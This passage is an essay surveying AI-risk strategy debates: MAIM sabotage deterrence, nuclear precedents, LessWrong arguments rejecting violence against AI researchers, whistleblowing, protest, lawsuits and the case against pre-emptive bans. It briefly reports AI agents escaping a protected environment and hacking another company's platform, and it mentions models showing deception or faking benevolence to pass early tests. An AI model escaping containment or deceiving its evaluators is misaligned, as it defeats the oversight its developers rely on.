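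They expect states to feel threatened by a rival's bid for superintelligence whether it succeeds or fails. A rival that controls its superintelligence may be able to invent weapons faster than anyone can respond, perhaps including a missile defence that makes other countries' nuclear weapons useless. If the rival loses control, the AI endangers everyone. In a reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that an American promise to use a superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia, and that even the builder's allies would have reason to worry about an accident. This part of the theory is the most useful for anyone who fears unfriendly AI, because two governments can disagree about whether a superintelligence would be safe and still both want to stop a rival from building one.

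A state would start by spying on a rival's project. If it grew alarmed, it would turn to covert interference, then to open cyberattacks, and to military force only as a last resort. Each step would warn the rival that worse could follow. Hendrycks and Khoja think such threats are realistic because today's leading AI projects are large, expensive and poorly protected.

The original paper predicted that the standoff would arise by itself, and separately proposed measures to make it safer. Governments would tell each other which activities they found intolerable and how they might respond. They would build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and would avoid fortifying them in ways that looked like preparation for a rush to build superintelligence. Over time they would add inspections and other verification. Hendrycks and Khoja see this as a route to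 a treaty, because states rarely accept intrusive inspections without a strong reason, and a rival's ability to wreck their projects would be one.

### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) threatens retaliation after an attack. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) threatens to interrupt a project before it is finished, so carrying out the threat could prevent the harm.

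A game-theory paper, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), gives a formula for the nuclear case. Suppose a surprise attack costs *I* to launch. With probability *π* it disarms the enemy and brings a gain of *V*. Otherwise the enemy retaliates and does damage *D*. The attack is worthwhile only if

*V* > (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*.

If *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, an attacker needs to gain about 12 when its chance of disarming the enemy is 90 per cent, 102 when it is 50 per cent, and 910 when it is 10 per cent. Weapons that can survive a surprise attack keep *π* low, so each side can wait rather than strike first.

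According to the paper, the race to AGI has no equivalent penalty because the winner would be too strong to punish, as Shulman and Armstrong had also warned. Waiting is therefore not safe. MAIM is meant to restore the penalty by imposing it earlier, while the leader's project is still vulnerable. The threat will stop working once the project is no longer vulnerable, and nobody knows when that will be.

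In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025), Wildeford and Delaney listed the conditions they thought made nuclear deterrence reliable. A missile launch is unmistakable, and the victim can see it coming and knows who fired. The victim's own weapons will survive the attack and reach their targets. Nuclear weapons don't launch themselves, and both sides understand all of this. Wildeford and Delaney found that AI clearly failed to meet several of these conditions, and they doubted that it met the others.

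Hendrycks and Khoja replied that some of these conditions matter only for retaliation. The prospect of losing a project to sabotage can deter its owner even if the owner would never learn who was responsible. That is fair, but it creates a difficulty for another part of their theory, in which states use early, limited attacks to warn a rival that it has gone too far. The victim of an anonymous attack learns very little about who objected or to what.

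### Vague red lines and poor visibility

Wildeford and Delaney also warned of what strategists call salami slicing. If the United States approaches superintelligence in small steps, China may not think any single step is worth a war. The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr raised a similar objection.

Hendrycks and Khoja answered by drawing a specific line at what they call an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that AIs carry out with full autonomy rather than as assistants to people. They also denied that deterrence needs exact lines. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without defining "sufficiently", and no rival has tested the threshold. Courts also apply inexact standards, such as "reasonable".

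The comparison with cyberattacks is weak, because nobody has a commercial reason to see how close they can get to destroying a power grid.

AI companies do have a commercial reason to approach their line, since automating more of their research helps them compete. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the early stages of an intelligence explosion may already be visible in the amount of AI engineering that coding agents now do. A company could keep a few people nominally in charge and insist that its research was not fully autonomous.

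The line may also come too late. David Abecassis, who later worked on MIRI's draft treaty, pointed out in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the theory assumes there is a level of progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt before smarter AIs follow. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, he thought a recursion might finish in days or weeks. They replied that most projections put it at months or years, and that states could agree on an earlier line if necessary. But an earlier line would cover more ordinary commercial work, and a threat to attack such work is harder to believe.

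Even a clear line is useless if nobody can tell when a rival has crossed it. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold described two kinds of mistake. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service and conclude that it was racing to build superintelligence. Or they might watch the chips closely and miss a new algorithm. R1, a model that cost far less to develop than its American competitors, surprised senior officials in Washington when DeepSeek released it in January 2025.

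False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose one suspicious project in twenty is a real bid for dominance, and analysts recognise 90 per cent of the real bids but also mistake 10 per cent of the harmless projects for bids. Only about a third of the projects they report will be real bids, so a government that attacked every reported project would attack about twice as many harmless projects as real bids.

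Hendrycks and Khoja agreed that poor visibility is dangerous but blamed the race rather than their proposal, arguing that frightened governments would misread each other anyway. They therefore want more transparency. Arnold might reply, as he argues in his essay, that spying good enough to judge a rival's progress is also good enough to steal its methods, so each side will resist it.

### Deterrence or only delay

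Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also doubted that a threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A country loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it might as well try.

Suppose that superintelligence is worth *G* to a state, that rivals stop its project with probability *q*, and that being stopped leaves the state worse off by *C* than giving up voluntarily. The threat deters only if *qC* is greater than (1 − *q*)*G*. If *C* is zero, the threat cannot deter unless sabotage is certain to succeed. Even if rivals succeed nine times in ten, *C* must exceed a ninth of *G*, which is a very large loss if *G* is the value of controlling the world.

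Hendrycks and Khoja gave three answers. First, a state that insisted on racing would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down. Second, if rivals concentrated their threats on the most dangerous methods, such as a recursion, the state might choose safer ones. Third, a state that ignored every warning would reveal its intentions, and others could plan accordingly. So MAIM might do some good even if it didn't prevent superintelligence altogether. This defence is sensible, but it is a weaker claim than the comparison with MAD suggests, because nuclear deterrence is supposed to prevent nuclear war, and only slowing it down would count as failure.

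### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. There have been few such attacks, but they are the closest thing to a test of the policy.

In June 1981 Israel destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France had supplied to Iraq. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) finds that Iraq's programme was drifting before the raid, without a firm decision to build a weapon. Afterwards Saddam Hussein's government began a secret weapons programme with far more staff and money, and ten years later it was close to being able to make a bomb. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended that programme, though many people remember the raid as a success because Iraq never got a bomb.

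An attack can backfire if the government responds by speeding up its project. If a project is four years from completion and an attack destroys two years' work, six years of work remain. If the government then doubles the pace, it finishes in three years, a year earlier than it would have without the attack. In this example, the attack delays completion only if the pace rises by less than 50%.

It doesn't always rise. Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and there is no sign that Syria rebuilt it.

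Stuxnet, a cyber operation against Iran's uranium enrichment, became public in 2010. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It seems to have disabled about a thousand centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and American officials estimated that it set Iran back 18 months to two years. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), Ivanka Barzashka found the evidence for its impact inconclusive and thought the operation might even have helped Iran on balance. Covert action looks like the part of MAIM least likely to start a war, but outsiders still disagree about what the best-known example achieved.

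Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. A leaked early American intelligence assessment put the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon later said it was up to two years. Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors could no longer account for some 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again. An attack that leaves the attacker unable to monitor the programme would be an especially serious problem for MAIM, which depends on states watching each other.

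China's nuclear programme, which nobody attacked, may be a more relevant case for rivalry between nuclear powers. The Kennedy administration considered action against the programme and sounded out Moscow about it, but China tested its first bomb in 1964 without interference. Soviet officials hinted at a strike in 1969, when China had only a small arsenal, but did not carry it out. Both superpowers were far stronger than China and strongly wanted to keep it from becoming a nuclear power.

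The analogy has limits in both directions. Iraq and Iran had no nuclear weapons and had not built much of their economies on the facilities they lost. But a short delay could matter more in AI. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025, so a year's delay to the American projects would have reversed the order. The delay would still reduce the danger from an unfriendly AI only if the attacker slowed down too, because otherwise it would just change which country launched first.

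### Escalation and early attack

Wildeford and Delaney thought the biggest problem with threatening sabotage was that the target might deter the sabotage by threatening to escalate. In 2018 the American government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders who took this seriously might prefer some risk of American domination to some risk of nuclear war. In early 2026 Mazarr argued in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could disable the other's whole AI industry without nuclear weapons, so the threat to do it was not credible.

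Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to picture either country going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a government might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AIs were clearly going through an intelligence explosion. James Fearon argued in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from a superintelligence, but a government that doubted this might still risk war over an advantage that wasn't real.

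In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review published in December 2025, Delaney gave a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gave a 60 per cent chance that it would resort to sabotage, and if it did, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. He multiplied these to get about a 25 per cent chance that such conflict would slow AI by at least six months.

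The 25 per cent figure seems to be the chance that the attacks delay American AI and the United States then gives way, not the chance of the delay alone. Delaney counted his second step as true only if the attacks delayed American AI by six months or more, so the first two steps together give a 42 per cent chance of that delay. The difference of 17 points covers the cases in which China does serious damage and the United States refuses to give way, which are also the cases most likely to end in a large war.

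Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, favour deterrence over racing but warn that it could go wrong if AI projects become resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattack. Only military strikes will then be left, and a state will have to choose between doing nothing and starting a war. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore ask states not to harden their projects too much. That is a lot to ask, because weak security also lets in criminals and smaller states, and a stolen superintelligence would be no safer than the original.

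States that think they are falling behind have another reason to act early. Arnold described a spiral in which each side fears the other will attack it once it looks close to success, so each considers attacking first. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing the leader's work. They think this danger comes from the race, and they are probably right that it would exist without their theory. They also think clear warnings would reduce it, but that depends on whether governments interpreted the warnings as limits or as preparations for an attack.

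*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash at RAND, examines what might tempt states into preventive war. Their work prompted a question in the newsletter Import AI about whether it is wise to convince leaders that AI will be powerful if that belief makes them more likely to attack. Rendall and colleagues see the same trade-off, since officials who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are unlikely to start a war over it but also unlikely to guard against losing control of it.

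### Resilience instead of threats

Mazarr's 2026 essay proposes Resilient Equilibrium, which is nearly the reverse of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would watch the other closely, keep up in AI development, and make its infrastructure and society harder to damage. He thinks MAIM misreads the Cold War, in which peace held because neither side could strike first and escape retaliation, not because both kept threatening to strike.

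Mazarr's plan depends on slow and uneven progress. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, with some fields far ahead of others and years of testing and manufacturing between a discovery and its use. If so, no country would suddenly gain control of the others. If he is wrong and an intelligence explosion gives one project a sudden lead, a promise not to interfere would protect that project when other states had the most reason to stop it.

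In April, two other RAND researchers, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), made a related proposal in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it.

The two camps therefore give governments opposite advice about security. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a secretive, heavily fortified race invites panic, while Mazarr wants to disperse and defend AI systems so that nobody is tempted to attack them. Mazarr's advice has stronger historical support for a contest between states that keep control of their AIs, but it offers much less protection against an unfriendly superintelligence. His programme includes alignment and control research, but a data centre that can withstand a foreign attack is also harder for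 other states to shut down if its owner loses control of the AI inside.

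## What private people can do, and why violence is rejected

Most people who fear an unfriendly superintelligence run neither a government nor an AI company. In 2011 and 2012, LessWrong users debated what such people should do, partly because critics kept telling them that their beliefs implied violence.

### The argument LessWrong faced

In 2011, one user explained why they would not donate to the Singularity Institute. The user argued that an AI that serves everyone is harder to build than one that raises a company's share price, so some company would build the second kind first, and its directors might have a legal duty to do so. In the user's view, people who believed this would end humanity should work as hard to stop such projects as to design a friendly AI. They would lobby against the projects and, with human extinction at stake, would be willing to use violence against researchers.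 The institute did neither, so the user could not take it seriously.

The user was testing the institute's sincerity and was not planning anything. After criticism, the user called the point about violence silly and proposed tracking dangerous projects and lobbying to cut off their funding. Another user raised nearly the same question that year in *Sarah Connor and Existential Risk*, named after the heroine of the *Terminator* films. The second user called it an armchair problem and hoped someone could suggest a less abhorrent answer. Readers reacted so strongly that the second user deleted most of the post.

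### Why the community rejected violence

Carl Shulman's reply in that thread won the most praise. He compared the question to stories about a ticking bomb, in which the reader is certain that a terrible act will save many lives. Nobody has that certainty in real life, and someone who feels it is more likely to be biased or to have overlooked something. Shulman wrote that in any plausible state of knowledge, the act would almost certainly worsen humanity's prospects "in the name of an unlikely and limited gain." He did not expect careful reasoners to make this mistake, but he feared that such discussions would encourage mentally unstable people and give them direction.

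A 2012 discussion, *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race*, shows why violence was unlikely to help. Investors had just put $15 million into Vicarious, an AI start-up, and a user feared that this would set off $450 million of similar projects over ten years, which the user estimated would pay for about 1,500 person-years of basic research. Another user answered that AI researchers had probably already done 150,000 person-years of work. Others pointed out that most ambitious AI projects fail, and that researchers who knew they were building an unfriendly AI would stop. An outsider therefore had no way to tell which project, if any, was dangerous.

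The harm from sabotage was much easier to predict. One participant in the 2012 discussion argued that sabotage would drive projects into secrecy, where neither law nor argument could influence them. The most reckless developers would be the least likely to respond to threats. The public would side with the victims and might come to regard everyone who warned about AI as a terrorist. To succeed, the saboteurs would also have to permanently stop every project in the world.

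Yudkowsky had made a more general argument in a 2008 series of posts on what he called ethical injunctions, which are rules against doing something even when you have thought of a good reason to do it. He argued that humans evolved to seize power and harm rivals while sincerely believing that they were helping their group. Someone who feels that they must do harm to save the world should therefore distrust the feeling, because people have it whether or not the harm is necessary. In the *Sarah Connor* thread, a commenter observed that countless people have concluded that they must kill a peaceful person to save the world, and that there is no evidence any of them was right.

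Suppose violence would save the world in one case in a million, and people judge each case correctly 99 per cent of the time. Only about one in ten thousand of those who concluded they had to act would be right. A person who follows a rule against violence without exception will do much better than one who trusts their own judgement, even if that judgement is very good.

The critic who had refused to donate doubted that these rules could bind people willing to add up gains and losses across trillions of lives. Another user replied that people adopt the rules because they expect following them to have the best consequences, given how often they misjudge individual cases, so the rules are not an extra value to weigh against saving the world.

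Yudkowsky had written that a bad argument should get a counterargument and never a bullet. One user in the *Sarah Connor* thread called this plainly wrong as a universal rule, and imagined an orator who was persuading a country to support the mass killing of slaves. But the same user felt unqualified to make such a decision about AI, and would only alert the authorities and competent researchers.

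Another reply was that if people know you will drop your ethics whenever you think the world is at stake, even your allies cannot trust you when it matters most. This is a practical problem as well as a moral one, because an inspection agreement depends on rivals letting each other's experts into their laboratories. They are unlikely to do that if people who share those experts' fears are threatening the staff.

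### "Only Law Can Prevent Extinction"

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set fire to a gate. Nobody was hurt (Bloomberg, *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman*, 2026). Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas. Authorities said he had written about AI's risk to humanity and had travelled to the city intending to kill Altman (CP24, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026). At a hearing on 8 July, new details emerged about the accused man's mental health, and a judge set a date for the preliminary hearing (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

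Within days of the attack, Yudkowsky published *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He argued that unlawful violence cannot prevent a superintelligence, no matter how desperate or sure of the danger a person is. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to shut it down, Google would replace him. If a government ruined one AI company, its competitors would buy the chips it would have bought. No single researcher is essential either, because someone else would find the missing idea a few months later.

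He added that stopping 5 per cent of AI research would not save 5 per cent of humanity but would only delay everyone's death slightly. The delay would be less than 5 per cent because research does not speed up in proportion to the number of researchers. If its speed grows with the square root of that number, for instance, losing 5 per cent of researchers slows it by about 2.5 per cent, and a superintelligence ten years away would arrive about three months late.

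This argument is stronger now than it would have been in 2008, when Yudkowsky thought one project might pull far ahead. If that happened, the case against private violence would depend more on people's inability to identify the project and on their unreliable judgement.

Yudkowsky also explained why he supports force by governments, including to enforce the treaty he favours. A well-run state uses force that people can foresee and avoid. They know that nobody will come for them if they pay their taxes, and they have to learn the rules of only a few authorities. Private violence can come from anyone for any reason. He wanted Altman to be subject to the same ban on superintelligence as everybody else, and to have no other violence to fear. He compared the situation to the one in 1945. People who feared the spread of nuclear weapons spent years building an international system to limit them,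 in which both the United States and the Soviet Union took part, instead of attacking the owners of uranium mines.

Some readers thought Yudkowsky had drawn the line in the wrong place. One pointed out states can be lawless themselves, and that Parliament fought Charles I in the name of laws the king was breaking. A reader in Russia wrote that laws there are so broad that everyone breaks some of them, so nobody can avoid the state's force by obeying. But the same reader said many Russian dissidents had rejected violence, because the regime was better at it and ordinary people would never have supported them. Yudkowsky had limited his claim to states that function well, and the leading AI companies are mostly in countries with working courts and elections.

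Another reader was uneasy that the essay spent so long on why violence would not work, when most people want to hear that it is wrong. Arguing that violence would not work can seem to leave room for it if that changes. In an online exchange about the attack, Yudkowsky denied that he would approve of terrorism if it worked, and pointed to his 2008 writing on why good ends do not justify such means among humans. The reader suggested that ordinary morality still applies at the end of the world because that is when people most need to trust each other.

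### Does political violence achieve its aims?

Yudkowsky says in his essay that nonviolent movements succeed more often than violent ones. The best-known figures come from Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who studied 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent.

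The political scientist Max Abrahms studied terrorism more directly in 2006, and a LessWrong user quoted his findings in reply to the 2011 critic. Abrahms looked at 28 groups on the US list of foreign terrorist organisations and found that they achieved three of their 42 policy aims. Groups did especially badly if they attacked civilians more often than soldiers. Abrahms thought governments judge such groups by their acts, conclude that they want to destroy the whole society, and see no point in making concessions. If so, an attacker who says he only wants a pause in AI development should expect people not to believe him.

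One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, who had reviewed the research on protest, gave a 90 per cent chance that peaceful protests work, an 80 per cent chance that violent protests do not, and a 40 per cent chance that violent protests backfire. Others objected that journals may be reluctant to publish findings that violence works, and that violent movements which win can rewrite their history. One cited members of the Weathermen, an American group that carried out bombings in the 1970s, who later held university posts. Another replied that the members' careers do not show that the group achieved its aims.

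These studies do not prove that political violence always fails, and few of their cases resemble a campaign against a profitable worldwide industry. But such a campaign would be harder to win than most of those cases, because it would have to succeed in every country at once.

### If the law never acts

A commenter asked Yudkowsky what should happen if the law fails to act, arguing that technology companies have the money to block any serious measure. The commenter also asked whether any moral principle makes private violence always wrong.

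One reply was that, on Yudkowsky's view, the result would be extinction. Another was that governments treat AI as a military priority, so private people trying to stop it by force would have to defeat the American and Chinese armed forces, which is much harder than winning a vote. A third commenter suggested that fear might change companies' incentives. The reply was that attacks probably lead companies to weaken their safety teams and make a treaty harder to reach.

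These replies answer the practical question better than the moral one. They show that violence would not become effective if law failed. Ethical injunctions come closer to answering the moral question, since a person who has lost hope in politics is in the state of mind that the rule is meant for. The politics may also be less hopeless than the commenter feared. In November, Democrats who had promised to regulate AI won control of Congress, as Swenson noted in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

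### Persuading researchers and cutting off money

Yudkowsky's claim about replacement also raises doubts about peaceful action, because competitors will replace a researcher who resigns or a company that closes. Several readers of his essay thought he went too far, arguing that a few months' delay could be useful and that local successes encourage others to follow. One of them distinguished local efforts that build a coalition for worldwide rules, as lawful action can, from those that make a coalition harder to build, as violence does.

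LessWrong users mainly hoped to persuade the people building AI. In 2011 they argued that most AI researchers are not selfish, and that an unfriendly AI would kill its makers along with everyone else. The critic who had refused to donate was less hopeful, having once worked for a company whose medical software increased child deaths, according to a study, and whose programmers joked about it.

One participant in *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race* wanted programmers to refuse unsafe projects together. AI programmers were in such demand that they could easily find other work. They would need guidance on recognising a dangerous project from inside, since managers may tell them very little. They would also need a confidential hotline for advice. A website would let them declare anonymously that they were willing to strike. This would partly answer the objection that they could be replaced,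 because nobody would have to walk out until enough colleagues had agreed to join them.

Cutting off funding for AI is harder than it looked in 2012, when the worry was a $15 million investment. Yudkowsky put the value of the chipmaker Nvidia at $4.5 trillion in April 2026, and an investor who sells shares in an AI company will find plenty of buyers. A law requiring AI companies to insure themselves against a catastrophic incident may work better. In November Anthropic told prospective shareholders that such an incident could do more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover, so the law could have much the same effect as a ban.

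### Whistleblowers

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed how much the American government was spying on people's communications. *Snowdenizing UFAI* (2013), a LessWrong post from the same year, suggested that AI researchers sign a pledge to fight unsafe projects through internal channels, with outside allies or by telling the public. ("UFAI" is short for unfriendly AI.)

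The main purpose was to slow down secret projects, not to produce leaks. If many of the best researchers had signed, the managers of a secret project could not fully trust their staff and would have to restrict access to files and reject good applicants, as the intelligence agencies did after Snowden.

Commenters found several problems with having researchers sign a pledge to expose dangerous projects. Employers would avoid anyone who had signed, so the most dangerous projects would end up with the fewest people who cared about safety. A leak might make a government speed up its project and hide it better. Leaks could also give a careful team's methods to a reckless one. One commenter proposed that people outside the field instead promise money to anyone who suffered for exposing a dangerous project. This would avoid the hiring problem, because researchers would not have to sign anything.

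Another commenter thought managers had little to fear from leaks. About five million Americans had high security clearances, and the commenter guessed that 10 to 20 of them had leaked secrets for ethical reasons in two decades. At that rate, a project with 5,000 staff would have one such leak every thousand years or more. Employees of AI companies have spoken out far more often. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the requirement after journalists reported it.

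The law now protects some of these people. A California law in force since January 2026 forbids developers of the most advanced AI from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to managers, the state attorney general or federal authorities. The largest companies must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Since August, the European Union's whistleblower rules have protected people who report violations of the AI Act. But California's law covers mainly employees whose job is to assess or manage safety risks, and it does not protect someone who goes to the press, which the 2013 pledge would have allowed. It also would not help much in a secret military project, the case the pledge's author had in mind, because leaking classified information is a crime. Insiders can still be valuable informants for a government looking for hidden projects.

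### Protest

Protesters have mostly tried to win public attention. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and others did the same outside Google DeepMind's in London. Neither company stopped its work. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay noted that a hunger strike puts pressure on others partly because the striker can end it at any time, which is not true of more drastic kinds of self-harm.

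A local campaign against data centres can grow into a wider cause. Yudkowsky told supporters of a proposed American ban on new data centres that a superintelligence could kill them just as easily from a data centre abroad. The supporters later added a rule against exporting AI chips to countries without similar regulations, and Yudkowsky was amazed that he might have influenced them.

### Lawsuits

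A court can order a company to stop without waiting for a new law. On 12 November 2026, four non-profits (the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) filed a *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Swenson reported that the non-profits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models.

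California's Unfair Competition Law lets a court forbid business practices that break other laws. The non-profits say that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as computer systems. The practices they call unlawful include developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

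The complaint relies heavily on the companies' own words. It cites Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who estimated a 25 per cent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". It also describes an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents escaped from a protected environment at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform. OpenAI did not find out until days later.

The non-profits must first show that they have the right to sue. Since 2004 the law has required private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. The groups say they had to divert resources from other work, and California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that this can be enough. They must then persuade a judge that mostly future dangers justify halting five companies' research now. By 13 November the companies had not filed a response and no court had ruled.

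California's attorney general has a narrower case. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of causing the July attack by testing dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. A judge could order better containment without deciding whether anyone should build a superintelligence, so this suit is more likely to succeed but would stop much less. Even if the non-profits won completely, the ruling would not bind developers in China, though it might make an American government more interested in a treaty that would.

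Companies also face legal risks if they slow down together. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had harmed paying customers by coordinating to slow AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Companies that slow down because a law or a court order requires it face much less of that risk.

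## The case against any pre-emptive stop

Some critics think any attempt to stop AI in advance is a mistake, either because the danger is too uncertain or because the attempt would do more harm than good. Many others object to one way of stopping it but would accept another.

### Waiting for evidence

In 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case for waiting in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread slowly, as earlier technologies did, because organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. In their example, a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible might steal them or ignore traffic laws, but its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it real power.

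Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research may be able to show it. They class it with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements would show which. No measurement can settle the risk of nuclear war in that way. Until research settles the question for AI, they argue, nobody can put a meaningful number on the risk. Car insurers have records of similar accidents and poker players have an exact model of the game, but forecasters of AI risk have neither, and their estimates differ by orders of magnitude. In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, a liberal state should not restrict freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

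Narayanan and Kapoor also think that limiting who can build powerful AI would make the world more fragile. If everyone relies on a few models, a flaw in one exposes every product built on it, much as worms in the 2000s spread through computers running Windows. Only researchers at a few companies could study the best models closely. If a model leaked anyway, society would be less prepared because it had neglected its other defences. They would rather invest in resilience, which includes better computer security, early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. They would also promote competition and open models, though they admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control.

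They have since extended the argument in the same institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. They call a measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts before anyone has shown harm, restricts people who did not cause the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. Controlling nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and some military action, even though bombs need enriched uranium. They argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck and that open models are only months behind the best. They therefore expect governments to extend controls from chips to open models, and perhaps to researchers' movements, and they ask supporters of controls where the controls would stop. They concede that AI may help attackers more than defenders for a while, and that restricting access might be useful in the short run.

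Much of this is persuasive about misuse, the main subject of the second essay, because keeping an ability from criminals today achieves little if they can soon download it. But a halt is meant to prevent the training of more capable AIs, and the largest training runs do have a bottleneck in specialised chips.

The paperclip robot is also an easy case, because it misbehaves while it is weak. An AI that only imitated a benevolent one, as Yudkowsky and his colleagues feared in 2010, would pass the early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models already show some deception, but they consider it an engineering problem and point out that developers can look inside the system and use other AIs to check it. They may be right. However, AI companies use new models in their own research before any customer sees them, so the first organisation to trust a model with something important is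 also the one in the greatest hurry. The critical essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that effects that are gradual at first may not stay gradual, but accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies might be right, since abnormal AI would make strong defences even more necessary.

Astronomers had years to measure the asteroid's path before 2032, but AI researchers have no guarantee that they will settle the question before somebody builds a superintelligence.

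Astral Codex Ten describes a more moderate position in its review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI call for a worldwide ban. Moderates take the danger seriously, but for now they would keep AI companies honest and study how AIs form goals, then act when the frightening systems are close enough to understand. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can predict which training run will be the dangerous one, which is also why they set their limit so low. They doubt that defences will always be ready in time. Engineers may eventually secure all critical computer systems against AI, but attackers could have capable AIs first.

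### Who would build it instead

The LessWrong post *Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire* (IABIED is the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*) argues that readers who put the chance of disaster between 10 and 90 per cent should care a great deal about who builds the first superintelligence. According to the post, a ban might stop the leading companies and let an underground laboratory win. Companies that saw a ban coming might also race to finish before it took effect. And a ban on publishing AI research might cover safety research too, since the two overlap, leaving the underground laboratory knowing even less about how to make its AI safe.

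A commenter from MIRI answered each point. Secret projects are more likely to exist now, when there are hardly any controls, though a badly designed ban could improve the chances of those that remain. A race brought on by the threat of a ban would happen sooner, with weaker and therefore less dangerous AIs. Companies might also adopt stricter safety policies to show that a ban was unnecessary. Safety research could continue in secret, as weapons research does at Los Alamos, and only work on things like algorithms and hardware would need to be secret.

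How much displacement matters depends on how much more dangerous the hidden projects would be than today's leading companies. Let *d* be the chance that a superintelligence from the leading companies causes a disaster, *h* the same chance for a hidden project, and *q* the chance that a hidden project succeeds despite the ban. If the companies would otherwise certainly succeed, and leaving aside what happens when the ban ends, the ban lowers the risk whenever *qh* is less than *d*. If *h* is 80 per cent and *d* is 40 per cent, *q* has to be below 50 per cent for the ban to help. If *d* is only 10 per cent, *q* has to be below 12.5 per cent. The objection is therefore serious for people who trust the present leaders and expect hidden projects to get around the ban, but much less so for anyone who thinks the leaders are nearly as dangerous as their replacements.

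The post predicted that a ban would leak because superintelligence would be fairly easy to build. It argued that once the big companies stopped, Yudkowsky's old fear of a programmer building it in a garage would return, especially as such a programmer could now use open models as components. A participant in the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* replied that sudden breakthroughs needing far less compute than the leading systems have been rare. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of Plan A adds that about 99 per cent of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that owners could declare.

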